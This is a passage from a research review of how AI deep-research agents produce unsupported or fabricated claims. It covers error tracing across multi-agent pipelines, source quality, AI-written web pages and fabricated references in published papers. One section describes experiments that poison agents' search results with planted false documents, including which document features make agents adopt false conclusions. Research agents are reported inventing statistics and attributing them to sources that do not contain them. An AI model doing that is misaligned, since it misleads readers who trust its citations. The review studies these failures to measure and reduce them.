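- Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's two chat models gave 16 to 24 and fabricated 3.2 to 4.8%.
- OpenAI's agent gave 41 and fabricated 3.5%.

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the number of links and the fabrication rate is about −0.2, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that models with more links always fabricate a smaller share. Without Google's agent, it is −0.65. The suspected rise in fabrication with more links therefore depends on that one product, and among the other nine, models with more links tended to fabricate a smaller share.

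In the ExpertQA results, the share of dead links doesn't consistently rise with the number of links either. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 10.7 links per question, of which 4.2% were dead, compared with 28.3 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4 and 8.5% for GPT-5.1. Some of these links came from the search tools' own lists, so the counts don't show how many citations each model wrote.

Even a clean pattern could not show whether citing more causes errors, because these models differ in much more than how often they cite. The same problem applies to Onweller and colleagues' finding that providers with more citations have lower accuracy, which they attribute to models dividing their attention among too many passages. OpenAI's agent and o3 are one counterexample, and the legal test has another. In its questions on European data protection law, a system built on GPT-5 made the most claims per answer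 (17.9) but had the smallest share of answers with an error (20.1%). A system built on the much smaller Llama 3 8B made substantially fewer claims, and 48.3% of its answers had an error.

Following one system as its number of claims changes is more informative. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) had research agents revise their own reports. When the agent LC ODR reflected on a draft and rewrote it, the new version had notably more claims, but a larger share of them were unsupported. This fits the idea that additional claims are weaker, although revision can also damage claims that were fine before. Revised reports from OpenAI's agent had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations than the originals, so something other than adding claims affected those reports.

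### Longer answers from the same model

The best controlled evidence on length comes from answers written without search. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. A program split each answer into individual facts, checked them against Wikipedia, and ran a Google search for any that Wikipedia didn't support.

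The share of facts that passed fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions. If the number of facts is proportional to length, a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one and almost nine times as many errors. Most of that increase comes from the additional facts, but each fact is also more likely to be wrong.

Part of the decline may come from the checking method. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 89% of facts, and it counts anything it can't confirm as an error. Longer biographies probably include more obscure details, which are harder to confirm even if they are true.

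Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations for the decline, using the biographies.

There is little evidence from model-written biographies that one error leads to more. An unsupported fact was slightly more likely to follow another one, with a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and almost none at greater distances. This calculation compares each fact with the average for its own biography, so it would miss errors concentrated in particular biographies. A more direct test inserted an error into the first sentence and let the model continue. The second sentence was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.0% after the original opening, and the full continuation was marginally more accurate than the original. But the example given of an altered fact is Harrison Ford's date of birth, and little else in a biography depends on that. An early mistake about which study or town a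 report is discussing could cause more errors.

**Length itself is an unlikely cause of errors in texts of a few hundred words.** GPT-4o wrote a section of about 100 to 500 words on a person's early or personal life, then 200 words on their career. The career section was about 92 to 93% accurate however long the first section was. Research reports are much longer, however. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found averages from about 1,245 tokens for Perplexity to over 9,000 for Gemini, and an agent also has search results and notes in its context.

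**The model runs out of facts it can state reliably.** Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split equally between two parts. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the text was split, rising from 86.0 to 88.3% for early life and career. Because the total length was the same, the researchers conclude that the model gives its most reliable facts first and then less certain details.

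This third explanation has the best support, but Zhao and colleagues could not observe what GPT-4o knew, and the checking method may again have penalized obscure facts. It also concerns knowledge stored in the model's parameters, whereas a research agent can search for more material. An agent would face the equivalent problem if it were asked for a longer report than the evidence it found could support. If the only source on Port Ansel's water use is a survey page with two figures, an agent asked for 2,000 words has to fill most of the report with other material.

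Precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, also doesn't have to fall as detail increases. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for both accuracy and detail. Precision rose 23.1 points to 68.1%, and the answers became 23% more detailed. A simpler training method had raised precision by 10.9 points but cut detail by more than a quarter.

No published experiment seems to have tested the effects of report length and amount of search separately in research agents. Such an experiment would give an agent the same notes and ask for reports of different lengths, then keep the length fixed and change the amount of search.

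### Claim density

The number of words is a poor guide to the number of claims. Suppose two 3,000-word reports each have an error rate of 5% per claim, but one makes 60 claims and the other makes 150. The expected number of errors is 3 in the first and 7.5 in the second, so the second has more errors per page even though its claims are just as accurate. Padding a report with general remarks would lower its errors per page without making any claim more reliable.

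No study appears to relate citation density to errors in research agents' reports. The nearest measurement is in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). Asta's reports ran from 1,500 to 4,000 words and typically had 74 to 78 citations in the text, or roughly two to five per 100 words. The study counts each citation as one claim, so a sentence with several facts and one link counts only once.

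Other agents cite so differently that report length is a poor guide to citation density. In *DREAM* (2026), Smolagents' open research agent wrote the longest reports but rarely attributed its claims to a source. Tongyi's agent wrote the shortest reports and gave no citations on two of the question sets.

### Position within a report

Some models make more errors near the end of a long response. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize documents of up to 8,000 tokens and divided each summary into fifths. For Llama 3.1 8B with the longest documents, the average support score was 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to get worse towards the end, but Mistral 7B mostly did not.

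The scoring may exaggerate this pattern because it compares each fact with one sentence of the source at a time and keeps the best match. A correct statement that combines several sentences can therefore score badly, and models often put such statements at the end. However, under the same scoring, the scores of human-written summaries of news articles recovered towards the end, while those of Llama's summaries did not.

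Yang and colleagues also found that Llama gave more weight to its own earlier text as the summary grew, whereas Mistral's weighting stayed fairly even. A comparison of two models can't establish that this caused the lower scores at the end of Llama's summaries. When Llama instead summarized a document in pieces and then merged the results, the score for the last fifth of the summary rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and most of the gap between the end and the rest disappeared.

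Accuracy doesn't decline steadily through shorter answers. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of model outputs, though many of those outputs had a dozen claims or fewer. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, accuracy fell from 97% in the first sentence to 92% in the second, and averaged 91% over everything after the first.

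None of these results apply directly to research agents, which may write each section from separate notes and so start afresh several times in one report. No published audit appears to give support rates by position in an agent's report. Onweller and colleagues' parser already records the position of each cited sentence, so their existing data could provide a first estimate.

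## Traces that locate the step where an error starts

With a recording of a run, researchers can compare what each agent wrote with the text it received. If the two disagree, the error began with that agent; otherwise, it came from an earlier step.

### Following a sentence back to its origin

Hirsch and colleagues start with a test of a single agent. It takes one sentence the agent wrote and everything the agent received, then runs three checks with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

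1. The judge copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. A program confirms that these passages really appear there word for word, and the judge decides whether together they support the whole sentence. If they support none of it or only part of it, the sentence has unsupported content, which the paper calls a hallucination.
2. The judge sets aside any passage that came without a citation. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on unsourced material.
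3. The judge looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the sentence fails as uncited. Otherwise the judge keeps only the passages whose citations all reappear in the sentence, and asks again whether they support it. If they don't, the citations are insufficient.

If $S$ is the set of supporting passages, $C_\sigma$ the citations on a passage $\sigma$ and $C_s$ the citations on the sentence, the last check uses only

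$$S_{\text{aligned}} = \{\sigma \in S : C_\sigma \neq \emptyset,\ C_\sigma \subseteq C_s\}$$

This rule is so strict that it can inflate the error rates of individual agents. If a note gives Port Ansel's 38 percent with two links, one to the survey page and one to a press release that repeats the figure, an orchestrator that keeps only the survey link fails, even though the survey page is enough. The rule has less effect on errors traced from a final report, because the trace only starts from sentences that their cited documents don't support.

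Hirsch and colleagues find those sentences by comparing the report with the documents saved in the run's log. Because they don't reload any pages, they avoid the paywalls and changed pages that complicate audits. They then test each failing sentence at the orchestrator. If it fails, they attribute the error to the orchestrator and end the trace. If it passes, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeat the test on that agent's sentence. They continue until a sentence fails or the trace reaches a raw page.

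Locating the error in the Space Force claim described earlier took three tests. The orchestrator's sentence passed because the researchers' notes supported it and the links matched. The researcher's note passed because the search tool's summary supported it. Only the summary failed, when the judge compared it with the retrieved pages. Between the note and the report, the claim gained another link and more cautious wording ("plans to integrate" instead of "will integrate"), which probably made it look more trustworthy.

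In another AI-Q run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling capacity on Google's Kubernetes service, which runs software on groups of machines. Its note included commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced the note to a general remark about scheduled limits and kept the link. This made the error much harder to catch, because readers could no longer test it by trying the commands.

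### Error origins in three systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran three open-source systems on the same 20 English questions from DeepResearch Bench. The third, TrajectoryKit, uses gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, for all its agents. The last row of the table is a rough estimate based on the recall and the share of errors with unsupported content, and it assumes one error per failing sentence.

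| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Final errors that are unsupported content | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |
| Sentences needing a citation that have unsupported content (estimate) | 13% | 8% | 88% |

MS-Agent had half the citation recall of AI-Q but probably no more unsupported content, so recall alone would be misleading. Most of MS-Agent's errors were faults in the citations. For example, its final reports sometimes cited the internal numbers of its agents' notes. Hirsch and colleagues ignored these citations because the numbers mean nothing to a reader. Most of AI-Q's errors were also citation faults, and in about half of its orchestrator's errors, the sentence had no citation.

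TrajectoryKit has a much more serious problem, which is that its orchestrator repeatedly attributed an invented, precise statistic to a source that doesn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on RACE, the benchmark's measure of report quality, so a high RACE score is weak evidence that the sources support a report.

Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each AI-Q agent and found faults in 30.9% of the orchestrator's and 70.8% of the researcher's. They conclude from the tracing that a fairly reliable agent can cause most of the final errors, which the separate error rates don't show. But the 84.7% for the orchestrator needs some caution, because the trace works backwards and stops at the first failure. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the link, the error counts against the orchestrator and no one checks the researcher's note.

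This could happen often. Of the researcher's faulty sentences, 79% had unsupported content, or about 56% of all its sampled sentences. The orchestrator may discard many of these, but missing links probably hide some of the rest. The orchestrator therefore probably originates less than 84.7% of the errors, and the 31% for unsupported content may be too low. The search tool's share is probably too low as well. Only 0.4% of AI-Q's errors were traced to it, which seems to be one error out of 236, presumably the Space Force one.

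### Summaries of one page and of several

The search tool's summaries were among the least reliable text in AI-Q. Each summary covered all the results of a query, and 62.0% of the sampled sentences had a fault. The rate was 0.9% in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which both summarized one page at a time. Passages copied from single pages were also fairly reliable, with faults in 3.8% for AI-Q and 6.4% for MS-Agent.

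This contrast suggests that combining pages causes errors, but the summaries also differ in other ways. AI-Q's summaries come from Tavily, a commercial search service that writes an answer from its top three results, and the model it uses is unknown. If Tavily drew on text that it didn't return, some correct statements would count as unsupported. MS-Agent passes along pages shorter than 2,000 characters word for word, which may help explain its very low rate.

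Comparisons within one system are more convincing. TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, and its error rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for researchers' notes and 92.5% for the orchestrator's text. In MS-Agent, the smallest model, GPT-5 nano, summarized single pages almost without error, while the larger GPT-5 mini, which drafts the report from many notes, had a fault in 61.6% of its sentences. Weak models therefore can't fully explain the errors. The stages also differ in instructions and length, so only a controlled experiment can isolate the effect of combining sources.

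The strength of the model seems to affect the type of error. In AI-Q, unsupported content made up 79% of the faults in the researcher's text but only 31% of those in the orchestrator's. The researcher runs on a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B. In MS-Agent, the share was 92% for the researcher, 78% for the agent that drafts the report and zero for the orchestrator. TrajectoryKit showed no such shift. However, both larger systems give their strongest model to the orchestrator, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the role. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating them would require runs with the same model in every role.

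The study's sample of 20 questions is also small. AI-Q's recall was 58.7% on these questions but 64.5% on all 50 English questions in the benchmark, which the study used to test two repairs. The study also left out tables.

The judge also makes mistakes. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdict matched the human one 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. It chose the same supporting passages as people in 75% of the relevant cases. If each verdict had a 76% chance of being correct and the mistakes were independent, a trace that needs three correct verdicts in a row, like the Space Force one, would be right only about 44% of the time. The true figure may be higher, since deciding whether a sentence passes is easier than choosing among the six labels used in the comparison. Still, traces that end at the orchestrator are more reliable than those that go further back.

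### DeepHalluBench

Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial products and one open-source Salesforce agent on DeepHalluBench, their set of 100 tasks. The first version of their paper, from early 2026, classifies errors by whether they occur in planning or summarizing, and by whether the agent adds something wrong or leaves out something it needs.

| | Adds something wrong | Leaves something out |
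|---|---|---|
| Planning | Steps that are irrelevant, repeated or based on an earlier unsupported claim | Ignores a condition in the question |
| Summarizing | Fabricated or misattributed claims | Passes over important retrieved material |

To check a run, a model first splits the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims. A claim in the final report has to match the documents it cites, while a claim in an earlier summary can match any document retrieved during the run. If a cited claim fails, the judge searches all the other retrieved documents to determine whether the claim was misattributed or fabricated. If a claim from an earlier summary fails, the judge checks whether it follows from claims that have already passed, because an agent may reasonably draw its own conclusions.

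The judge receives only the five best-matching passages for each claim, so it can miss support elsewhere, which pushes the measured error rate up. It is also instructed to accept a claim when in doubt, which pushes the rate down.

To measure omissions, Zhan and colleagues group similar retrieved passages into clusters and rank these by relevance. Each ignored cluster $c$ adds a penalty

$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

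where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the cluster, $R_c$ is its rank (1 is the most relevant) and $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. An agent that ignores three passages in the top cluster but uses four less relevant clusters gets a penalty of 12. The final score divides the total by an estimate of the worst possible total, so it runs from 0 to about 1.

Across six agents, the share of claims that were fabricated or misattributed ranged from 22% for Google's to 32% for Salesforce's. OpenAI's and Grok's agents fabricated about 15% of their claims, while Salesforce's misattributed more than 20%. Fewer than 5% of planned actions were faulty, but some agents often ignored conditions in the question. OpenAI's agent left 4% of these conditions unaddressed, and Salesforce's left 29%.

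These error rates are not typical, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the tasks on which Google's agent had made the most errors and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. A later version of the paper describes choosing tasks with two open-source agents instead of Google's. Where the product shows its intermediate steps, the rates also include claims from those steps that may not have reached the report.

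Agents that overlooked more material didn't tend to make more unsupported claims. Salesforce's agent had by far the lowest omission score, 0.10, but the highest rate of unsupported claims. Perplexity's agent had an omission score of 0.39 and one of the lowest rates. Six products are too few to rule out a link, and an agent that retrieves little also has little to overlook.

When a question had no answer, the correct response was to say so. Google's agent never did, while Salesforce's did 80% of the time and Qwen's 72%. But Salesforce's and Qwen's agents answered none of the 25 comparable questions that had an answer, so their high scores probably reflect a habit of giving up rather than an ability to recognize missing evidence. OpenAI's agent got 28% of each set right.

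Misattribution also accounts for most of the unsupported numbers that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced in papers by AI agents that run their own experiments. Of 53 such numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as another run or measure, and the other six were missing from the files. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the sample, the misattributed share was 81%. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the overhead of a quantum circuit, but in the files 1.57 was a running time in seconds. These agents write from files of similar numbers, so the share may well be lower in reports based on web pages.

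### How early errors spread

An unsupported claim in an early summary can become the basis for later ones. Zhan and colleagues linked one error to another whenever the second appeared to depend on the first, then followed the links back to the errors that started each chain. They could do this for only three agents because the other products didn't show enough of their intermediate work.

In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that set off further errors occurred in the first third of the run. In Salesforce's agent, more than 40% occurred in the last third. Some concentration at the beginning is inevitable, because an early error has more later steps to affect and an error in the last step has none. The Google and OpenAI results are therefore weaker evidence of a poor start than they seem. This effect can't explain the late errors in Salesforce's agent, though 40% is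 not far above the third expected if errors were spread evenly.

The links are also uncertain. A program connects two unsupported claims if the first implies the second, but an agent could make both mistakes independently, for example by misreading the same page twice. Steps planned on the basis of an unsupported claim are more direct evidence of a link, but they were rare. Even Google's agent, which was especially prone to this, planned only about 1.7% of its actions that way.

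Zhan and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and reran 20 tasks. Among the errors that spread, the share occurring late in the run hardly changed (from 43.4% to 42.7%), so they attribute the pattern to the agent's workflow rather than its model. The published comparison covers the timing of errors but not their number, so weak models could still produce more unsupported content, as Hirsch and colleagues suspect.

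Agents also relied more on material they had found early in a run. They used far fewer retrieved passages in later stages, even though the search results became more relevant. The evidence that agents prefer information repeated across sources is weaker. A cluster of passages counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger clusters have more chances to count. A later version of the paper compares clusters of similar relevance and still finds the preference, but this comparison doesn't correct for cluster size.

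People checked parts of this evaluation on 20 further runs, which contained about 8,800 actions and claims. In the first round, 71% of the items they reviewed had a discrepancy. After Zhan and colleagues revised the judge's instructions twice, the share fell to about 4%. If they used the same runs in every round, as the description suggests, the judge may do worse on new ones.

### Early or late

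The two studies seem to disagree about when errors begin. Hirsch and colleagues blame mainly the last agent in AI-Q, while Zhan and colleagues find many early errors in two commercial products. Much of this difference comes from how they trace errors. Hirsch and colleagues work backwards and stop at the latest failure, but Zhan and colleagues continue to the earliest one they can connect. DeepHalluBench also has no category for missing links, which are the largest group of errors at AI-Q's orchestrator. If a researcher agent invented a number and the orchestrator removed its link, the two teams could reasonably disagree about where the error started.

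These studies agree that agents pass on unsupported claims without rechecking them. They also agree that invented content and misplaced citations are both common, though the proportions vary greatly between systems. The studies find that most errors occur in text that agents write from retrieved material.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supports this last point for questions with short answers. It covers 2,790 runs from two agent systems with three different models. Two other models proposed errors, and human experts checked them against the full record. About 68% of all runs, and 36.9% of those that ended with the right answer, had at least one error that affected the path to the answer. The agents searched often but seldom made errors when they did. Relative to how often each stage occurred, errors were much more common when the agent made a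 decision or wrote its final answer.

These studies do not rule out search results as a source of errors. Zhan and colleagues leave the search stage out of their taxonomy because it depends on an outside search engine, and Hirsch and colleagues assume that the retrieved pages are correct. Wang and colleagues look for errors that evidence within the run can reveal. In all three studies, an error copied accurately from a page counts as supported unless another page in the run contradicts it.

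## Poor, spam and AI-written web pages as sources

A standard citation check misses errors that were already in the source. If an agent copies the wrong figure for Port Ansel, 83 percent, from a content farm (a site that mass-produces cheap articles to rank high in search results) and links to the page, the citation would pass all three checks that Onweller and colleagues ran, because the link works, the page is on topic and it contains the figure.

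If $s$ is the share of claims that pass the check, and $w$ is the share of those claims that are false because the cited page is wrong, then a share $sw$ of all claims are false but correctly cited. The best model in that audit passed on 77% of its citations, so if $w$ were 5% (a made-up value), about 4 in every 100 claims would be false but correctly cited. An agent that followed its sources more closely would make slightly more of these errors, because it would copy more of their mistakes.

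Some evaluators therefore rate the sources as well. Anthropic uses a model to score its agents' reports on source quality, meaning whether they use primary sources rather than weaker secondary ones. The same model also scores "factual accuracy", but this only measures whether claims match their sources, so it would not catch the 83 percent. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 3,996 pages cited by language models and search tools on eight measures, including the accuracy, objectivity and freshness of the page itself.

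### Which pages agents choose

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that early versions of its research agents preferred content farms as sources. This is still the best-known example of poor source choice by research agents. Anthropic added rules about source quality to the agents' instructions and says this helped, but it published no figures, so the size of both the problem and the improvement is unknown. If the instructions helped, the agents could probably already recognize some poor pages and find better ones but weren't doing so.

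*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) examined reports that OpenAI's and Google's agents wrote about language-technology research. Both agents tended to cite social media, including Facebook and Reddit, and relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original studies. A survey can be an excellent source, but whoever wrote it may have misread the original studies.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, counted how often agents use pages that the public can edit or post on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. Over 176 questions, these pages made up 17 to 23% of the URLs that three open research agents retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's agent. These percentages include useful sources. Wikipedia is often reliable, and the reports got worse when the researchers removed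 all such pages. Many of the questions were also about topics that people discuss a lot online, such as restaurants and antivirus software. The agents often retrieved the same few pages for different questions. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A mistake on a page like that can end up in many reports, which will then agree with each other.

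Most other audits of source quality cover chat assistants with search, which give shorter answers than research agents. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) rated 86% of Perplexity's sources as credible and only 0.7% as not credible. GPT-4o and GPT-5 drew on a wider range of sites and cited unreliable ones more often. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) found that ChatGPT's health sources came from sites with high authority scores, a search-marketing measure of how well a site is likely to rank in search results. Yet 64.7% of the pages named no author, 60.8% listed no references and 70.4% had no statement of medical review. A page can be accurate without any of these, but a high authority score doesn't guarantee that an expert checked the page.

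Searching can make an answer worse when unreliable pages are common. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's yes-or-no answers with and without Google Search, changing nothing else. In most cases the agent was more inclined to accept risky medical treatments after searching, often because it found unreliable pages such as blogs about personal experiences.

Even so, most cited pages seem to be more reliable than the model's memory. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), claims that the cited pages supported scored higher for factuality than claims that no retrieved page supported. The comparison isn't controlled, though, and the unsupported claims may concern harder subjects.

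### AI-written pages

A growing share of the web pages available to agents contains text written by language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 with two AI detectors. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text. They estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central, which include small-business and personal sites. It was also lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

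In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, then ran a detector on the pages the chatbots cited. The detector classed about 16% of the sources as AI-generated.

The assistants seem to cite AI text about as often as it occurs on the web. The audit's 16% is lower than the 24% for the whole web, but the audit is older. Most of its questions come from a collection that ended in May 2025, and the paper appeared a year later. At the growth rate that Visokay and colleagues found, the share for the whole web would have been about 14% in May 2025 and 22% when the paper appeared. The comparison is rough, because the two studies handle AI-edited text and detector errors differently.

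It also can't show whether agents prefer machine-written text. To test that, researchers would have to offer an agent two pages with the same facts, one written by a person and one by a model, and record which one it uses.

The figures for ChatGPT's health sources are even less certain. The detector could classify only about half of the pages, and it labelled 22.6% of those as AI-written. Even if it made no mistakes, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 61%, depending on how many of the unclassified pages were AI-written.

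More importantly, none of these studies measured how often the AI-written pages were wrong, so the share of citations that go to such pages is not an error rate. AI text is a concern because models make things up and can produce pages cheaply, but a business owner may have used a model to tidy up a correct list of opening hours, and a person may have typed the wrong figure on the page about Port Ansel.

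### Experiments with planted documents

Testing whether agents accept false pages requires knowing which pages are false, so Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, created their own for the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench. For each question, they chose one false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the material the agents could retrieve, without publishing them on the web. They then tested two open-source agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models, and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion.

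No report endorsed the planted conclusion when the search results contained no planted document, but an average of 54.7% did when they contained one. Adding more made little difference, with rates between 58% and 61% for two to five documents. A model judge counted the endorsements and agreed with people on 99.7% of 300 reports. Deciding whether a report endorses one given conclusion is easier than checking hundreds of claims against web pages.

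The 54.7% figure counts whole reports, not individual claims. It also does not estimate how often agents believe false pages on the real web, because each document addressed the exact question. Some documents also described a method or event that did not exist, so the agent may have found no page that directly contradicted them.

Zhu and colleagues then varied the documents to find out what makes agents believe them. Position in the search results hardly mattered. Adoption was 66.2% when the false documents were at the top and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. The researchers suggest the agents relied more on relevance than on rank. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which agents passed over good pages further down the results. But a content farm and an academic paper differ in much more than rank, and rank may matter more when an agent can choose from many equally relevant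 pages.

Signs of reliability had a larger effect. Documents attributed to high-authority institutions misled the agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for low-authority ones. Documents written like academic papers also misled them in 61.0% of reports, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. The agents did discount weak sources, but not by much, and they responded to signs that any document can display.

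Google's agent discounted low-authority sources much more. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when given high-authority documents but only 8% when given low-authority ones. Zhu and colleagues could not alter the agent's search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files while it also searched the web. The agent may treat such files differently from pages it finds itself.

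The timing of the false document mattered most. Its conclusion was adopted in 40.5% of reports when it was there from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. An agent with searches left can find better evidence, or may lose the false document along the way. When the document was there from the start, WebThinker, which compresses what it reads, adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports, while DeerFlow, which passes documents on more directly, did so in 53.3%. The traces by Hirsch and colleagues showed that compression adds errors in some systems, but here it may also have removed some.

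The agents' models could recognize these documents as false. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools examine each document, and kept only those that all five rejected. Three of the five later ran the agents. The result therefore shows that an agent can accept a document that its own model would reject if asked to check it. Because of how the documents were selected, it doesn't show that models can spot any false page. When Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified, adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report reduced it to 20–58%.

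*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested agents on a simulated web where each search returned ten documents. Agents became more likely to accept a false claim as more of the ten were fabricated. When all ten were, agents that relied on search alone accepted the claim 98.7% of the time. Accepting the claim is reasonable if an agent knows nothing else, but searching more doesn't help when every page repeats the same false claim.

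In pilot tests for *The Synthetic Web* (2026), models struggled to tell sites of medium credibility from those of low or high credibility, so the main experiment left out the medium ones. Many pages on the real web are probably of medium credibility, so experiments that use only clearly good and clearly bad sites may make agents look better at judging sources than they are.

### Invented references in published work

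An agent can also pick up a fabricated source from a published paper. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of references in biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Topaz's team examined 2.47 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. Of the 97.1 million references they checked, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

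The rate of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference grew slightly less, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

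The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the audit could not establish the cause. Practical Neurology lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Topaz did, however, tell CBS News for *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that an AI app had inserted an invented reference into one of his papers, and that the reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

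The true number of fabricated references is probably higher than 4,046. The audit began with 126 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, and left out those without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper is less likely to have. The researchers also tested how many flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed.

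Even so, copying from the literature can explain only a small part of what agents fabricate. The papers had about 39 checked references each, so the fabrication rate in early 2026 was roughly one reference in 6,900, or 0.014%. In the biomedical answers that *OpenBioRQ* examined, 0.7% of citations had an identifier that did not exist, about 50 times that rate. Copying could account for the difference only if the audit had missed nearly all the fabricated references in the papers.

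The risk is greater for an agent that opens one of the affected papers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Review articles, which research agents rely on heavily, had a 57% higher rate than other papers. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so agents can still find them.

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and checking references, examined an October 2025 report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG on how companies use AI agents. GPTZero concludes in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 loosely matched a real source but had a reworded title, a wrong author or another false detail, and 12 were too vague to trace.

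GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and its count depends on treating a reworded title as a serious fault. It also applied this standard unevenly, since three of the five citations it counted as accurate have a wrong author or year. More seriously, many sources did not support the report's claims. Of the 33 sources GPTZero could identify, it judged that 12 supported the claims, 7 partly supported them and 14 did not. For instance, the report cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway as evidence that the railway has AI agents, but the press release does not mention AI. Of the five citations counted as accurate, only one fully supported its claim.

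The Financial Times also verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and all the organizations named in the disputed examples, including UBS and Britain's National Health Service, rejected the claims about them. Going Concern, an accounting news site, says that KPMG's report has since been removed. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* includes no response from KPMG, and no public reply seems to be available. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the citations and many of the examples, which seems likely from the pattern of errors but is unconfirmed.

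GPTZero found that trade publications had repeated claims from KPMG's report, and it showed conversations in which ChatGPT and Gemini cited the report. One repeated claim is that 55% of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority". In KPMG's own survey of chief executives from the same month, 71% called it "a top investment priority". The wording differs, so both figures could be right. But if the 55% figure is wrong, an agent that quotes it and links to the report, or to a news article about the report, would still pass a citation check.

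### How many errors come from bad pages

No study appears to have estimated what share of research agents' errors come from wrong or unreliable pages. The closest figures are in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to check 100 runs of each of two open-source research agents for three kinds of error.

| Reports with this error, out of 100 | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
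|---|---|---|
| Ignores conflicting sources or relies too much on some | 10 | 23 |
| Makes claims that the retrieved evidence does not support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifts from the question | 51 | 7 |

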